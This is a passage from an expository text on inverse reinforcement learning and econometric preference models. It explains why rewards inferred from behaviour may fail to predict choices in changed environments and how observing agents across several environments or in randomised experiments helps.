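The choice between these models depends partly on whether agents differ in what they want or in how well they pursue it, and behaviour often fits both explanations. Choices alone don't separate β from the scale of the rewards, so someone who takes the better option more often than another person may be more skilled or may just care more about the difference between the options.

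Clustering by reward hides this ambiguity because it fixes β. If we applied Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method to the three-action example with unrestricted rewards, we would infer that the random choosers are indifferent between the actions. But they might want the best action and be unable to recognise it. Teaching could help them in that case, but it would waste the time of people who really are indifferent.

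Having more actions to compare can rule out some explanations of how people differ. If people have the same action-values and differ only in β, their log-odds for every pair of actions must differ by the same factor. Two people whose preferences over three actions are 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0.5, 0 may therefore differ only in skill. A third person with preferences of 1, 2, 0 must differ from them in some other way, because no positive β reverses the order of two actions. This person could have a different goal or make a systematic error about the same goal.

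Beliaev and Pedarsani's model gives each demonstrator a bias and a precision, so it can describe all these cases, but the demonstrators' behaviour doesn't always distinguish them. Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so subtracting any amount from every εᵢ and adding it to θ leaves the predictions unchanged. The model could even set θ to zero and give each demonstrator an unrelated reward. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases, which in effect makes θ an average of what the demonstrators seem to want. Individual mistakes then tend to cancel out, but a mistake that everyone makes becomes part of the estimated goal.

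Differences in skill are easier to separate from differences in goals in chess, where nearly everyone is trying to win and a lower rating therefore indicates less skill. In their Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues gave their model of the person the intended house, so the goal was already known. Where neither goals nor skill are known, a researcher can first assign people a goal and measure their skill at it, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they fitted β. The researcher can then attribute any remaining differences to goals, provided that people are as skilled at pursuing goals they choose for themselves as they were at pursuing the assigned one.

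## Predicting an agent in a changed environment

The main argument for assuming optimality is that a researcher who has separated an agent's goals from its skill can try to predict what the agent will do when conditions change. If the researcher knows the reward, they can apply it to the new conditions and work out the behaviour again, whereas a fitted policy can only repeat the old behaviour.

### Recomputing behaviour from a reward

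A traveller whose reward falls by 0.4 for each minute of travel chooses between a bridge, which takes 10 minutes, and a tunnel, which takes 15. The reward for the bridge is 0.4 × 5 = 2 higher, so a soft-optimal model with a temperature of 1 predicts that the traveller takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88. Roadworks then add 10 minutes to the bridge, making it 5 minutes slower than the tunnel. With the same reward, the soft-optimal model now predicts the bridge with probability 0.12, while a directly parameterised policy fitted to the old choices still predicts it with probability 0.88.

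Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. He objected to forecasting the effects of a new economic policy from behaviour under the old one, because people's best decisions change when the policy does. Cao and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to look for the specific reward an agent faces, since a reward that merely fits the agent's current behaviour may predict the wrong behaviour in a different environment.

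Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied too little to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated people's preferences under the high tax and recomputed the whole car market under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Because these results are forecasts, they illustrate what the method can be used for but don't establish that its predictions are accurate.

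The traveller example slightly understates what fitted policies can predict. Suppose a modeller sets the preference for each route to −θ × minutes. Fitting this directly parameterised policy to the old choices gives θ = 0.4, and the fitted policy also predicts 0.12 after the roadworks. The other fitted policy failed because travel time was not one of its inputs. Rawat and Rust likewise note that models without preferences can predict some effects of a policy that has varied enough to serve as an input.

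Rewards have a clearer advantage when there are many decisions, because a delay far along a route should affect choices made much earlier. With a reward model, the modeller can compute this effect by solving the soft Bellman equation with the new travel times, whereas a policy network must have learned it from examples. But the modeller has to know the new travel times and be able to solve the equation. Rawat and Rust point out that even an accurate reward can produce poor behaviour if the model of the environment is poor.

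### Equivalent rewards that make different predictions

The reward model succeeded because the modeller assumed that the traveller cares about minutes. Assuming only that the traveller is soft-optimal would not have been enough, because any policy π that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the reward τ log π(a|s), and this reward reproduces π in every environment. It gives every state a soft value of zero. New transition probabilities only change how those zeros are weighted in the soft Bellman equation, so the soft values stay at zero and the soft-optimal policy is still π.

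Suppose we treat each minute of the traveller's journey on the road as a separate state. The log-policy reward is then the logarithm of each choice's probability, which is −0.13 for the bridge and −2.13 for the tunnel. Each minute after that has a reward of 0, because the traveller can only continue and log 1 = 0. The roadworks add ten more minutes with a reward of 0, so the model still predicts a probability of 0.88 for the bridge, as the fitted policy does.

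Different rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well but give conflicting predictions when the environment changes. A pupil who studies with probability 0.73 might enjoy studying, with a reward of 1 for it, or hate it, with a reward of −8 for studying and 10 at the next step for having passed. If the exam becomes harder, so that studying leads to a pass only half the time, a pupil who enjoys studying still studies with probability 0.73. For a pupil who hates it, with a discount factor of 0.9, studying is now worth −8 + 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, and the probability of studying falls to 0.03.

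The predictions differ because the rewards differ by a shaping term. This term contains the old transition probabilities, so it can affect behaviour in a new environment. Rawat and Rust warn that, for this reason, a self-driving car that learned its reward from city traffic could fail on country roads.

The effect of a known change in the rewards is easier to predict. Suppose a parent pays the pupil to study, which adds 1 to the reward for studying. Studying is then worth 2 more than television whether or not the pupil enjoys it, and the probability that the pupil studies rises to 0.88. Even the log-policy reward gives this correct prediction, because the transition probabilities are unchanged and the shaping term still cancels. Rawat and Rust cite 2021 work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about new circumstances are reliable even when the reward is ambiguous.

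To remove the ambiguity, economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". An analyst who assumes that having passed is worth nothing in itself will conclude that the pupil enjoys studying. The model will fit the pupil's behaviour perfectly but may be badly wrong about the harder exam. The assumption is easier to defend in some settings, such as when Peter Lee and colleagues modelled readers of serialised fiction and set the reward for giving up on a story to zero.

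Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also help. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. An ant trained by GAIL, which imitates an expert by learning to fool a classifier, failed completely. Their method, AIRL, learns a reward and a shaping term separately and discards the shaping term. The ant learned to crawl using the remaining reward. They prove that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. If the reward may also depend on the action, the split between reward and shaping is no longer unique.

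### Observing the agent in several environments

Observing the same agent under different conditions can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose a researcher watches the pupil prepare for both the original exam and the harder one. Let x be the reward for studying and y the reward for having passed, and set the rewards for television and for not passing to 0. The original behaviour gives x + 0.9y = 1. If the pupil studies half the time for the harder exam, then x + 0.45y = 0, so y is about 2.2 and x is −1. This pupil dislikes studying, but much less than the reward of −8 implied.

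Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward and the same known temperature, but face transition probabilities P₁ and P₂ and have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

τ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = τ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

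We know the policies, so the only unknowns are the soft values v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so at best we can determine everything except that constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for this that a computer can check. Write the transition probabilities for action a as matrices P₁(a) and P₂(a), let I be the identity matrix, and stack the following blocks for all the actions into one matrix M:

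[ I − γ₁P₁(a)   I − γ₂P₂(a) ]

The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

rank(M) = 2n − 1

where the rank is the number of independent equations. In 100 trials with random transition probabilities, 18 states and 5 actions, M always had the required rank of 35. On a 10 × 10 grid, it was enough to change how often a random move replaced the intended one from 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Observing agents with different discount factors on the same grid was also enough.

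Even when the rank condition holds, the reward can be hard to estimate. If studying for the harder exam led to a pass 95 per cent of the time, an error of 0.1 in the measured value of studying would cause an error of 2.2 in the estimated reward for passing. With a pass rate of 50 per cent, the error in the reward would be only 0.22. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations give reliable answers from estimated policies only if the environments differ enough.

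Some rewards remain ambiguous however many agents we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. If a farmer can't change the weather, an extra reward for every sunny day doesn't affect any of the farmer's decisions. We therefore don't need to know about that reward to predict what the farmer would do in a drier year, though it could matter if the farmer were able to move somewhere sunnier.

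We can therefore sometimes predict behaviour without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two experts gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. They could not identify the reward with any number of experts, but after four experts with different wind patterns, more experts gave no further information about it. The recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

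Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest, with 400 combinations of capital and productivity. Identifying the reward required M to have rank 799, but its rank was only 552. Even so, the firm's behaviour at two levels of volatility was enough to predict its behaviour at 15 times the higher level. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, the firm's behaviour at the two levels determined all three weights exactly.

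Route-choice records naturally contain this kind of variation, because each destination changes which roads are useful while the reward for driving on a given road stays much the same. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A reward with so many parameters can still be quite restrictive if it has to fit trips to every destination.

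### Choosing which environments to observe

Changing the environment can be much easier than collecting demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose from a set of environments where to observe the expert next.

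The learner first takes the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. An environment reveals a lot about a part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial round, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may also have a loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

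The tests of the method used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 environments to choose from. The table gives 100 times the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In one test the available environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
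|---|---|---|
| Reward, learner chooses environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, which shows that inferring a reward isn't always enough for transfer. The reward had a separate parameter for each state and action, so its form imposed almost no restrictions that could make up for the information missing from a single environment. Observing several environments supplied that information. Choosing them carefully helped most when some differed more than others, and didn't help when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

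In another test, the learner could choose from 100 mazes, and it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in an open maze of this kind, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. These results come from a version that skips the initial round. The proofs cover the version that includes it, which needed about 60 demonstrations to do as well.

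Villin and colleagues also consider an expert whose inverse temperature β_E differs from the value β that the learner assumes. The expert then behaves as if its reward were β_E/β times the true one, and the learner recovers this rescaled reward. They show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to (β_E/β − 1)² when the mismatch is small, and that more demonstrations do not remove it.

This loss matters for training a better agent, but it doesn't affect predictions of the same expert. If we assumed a temperature of 2 for the traveller, we would infer a penalty of 0.8 per minute, and the model would still predict 0.12 after the roadworks because the errors in temperature and penalty cancel. They would not cancel if the roadworks also made the traveller more careless. Villin and colleagues' analysis excludes this case because it requires a single rescaled reward to explain the expert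 in every environment.

### Forecasts tested on real people

The experts in these simulations maximise the assumed objective by construction, but real people may not. Economists have tested whether a model of people's preferences can predict their response to a new policy. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, recommend using randomised experiments for this. Researchers fit the model to the control group, which does not experience the policy, and use it to forecast the treatment group's behaviour. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a poor forecast points to a fault in the model. Researchers in this field often adjust a model until it fits the data they have, and the test also guards against this.

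David Wise carried out the first test of this kind in 1985, as far as Todd and Wolpin know. He estimated a model of housing demand from families who received no rent subsidy, and compared its forecast with the behaviour of families who were offered one. Todd and Wolpin revived the approach in 2006 with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families on conditions that included their children attending school. A model estimated without data on any payments can predict how families respond to them, because paying for school attendance changes the choice between school and work much as a lower wage for the child does, and wages already vary.

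Rawat and Rust report that the 2006 model accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. Lee and colleagues' model of fiction readers did the same in their own field experiment. These successes are stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the models had to predict responses that were not in the data used to fit them. But Todd and Wolpin require only that forecasts be "sufficiently" accurate, which leaves the standard to the researcher. Success with one kind of change also doesn't guarantee success with another. A model that predicts how families respond to payments might still be wrong about the effect of building more schools.

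Earlier comparisons were less encouraging. In the 1970s, American researchers ran experiments with a negative income tax, which guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment as people earn more. Gary Burtless reviewed the results in 1987 and found that working hours appeared somewhat more responsive to tax in estimates from ordinary data, including those from economic models, than in the experiments. The experiments had their own design problems, so Todd and Wolpin do not assume the experimental results are more accurate.

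A 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde did more damage to economists' confidence. He used a randomised trial of a job training programme to check several standard ways of estimating its effect without randomisation. Their estimates differed from each other and often from the trial's result. In a 2020 draft of their survey, Todd and Wolpin describe the range of estimates as too wide to be useful. They also describe later work on another training programme, in which such methods reproduced the experimental results only when participants and non-participants came from the same data sources and local labour markets, and the data covered what influenced people's decision to take part.

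LaLonde's results helped to turn many economists against models of preferences, although he was testing methods for estimating the effect of a programme that had already run, using data on people who had taken part. The methods' failures show how hard it is to compare groups that differ in unrecorded ways, which is a problem for anyone who works with such data. They provide little evidence about whether a correctly estimated reward carries over to a new policy.

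Even the right reward can give a wrong forecast if people's beliefs are wrong. On the first morning of the roadworks, a traveller who hasn't heard about them will probably take the bridge as usual, so the fitted policy's 0.88 is the better prediction. Most economic models of sequential choice assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities of what will follow each action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Rust and others question this assumption. Servers want to win the game, so the researchers could treat the reward as known and infer beliefs from where the players chose to serve. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because of distorted beliefs about how their serves affected their chances of winning.
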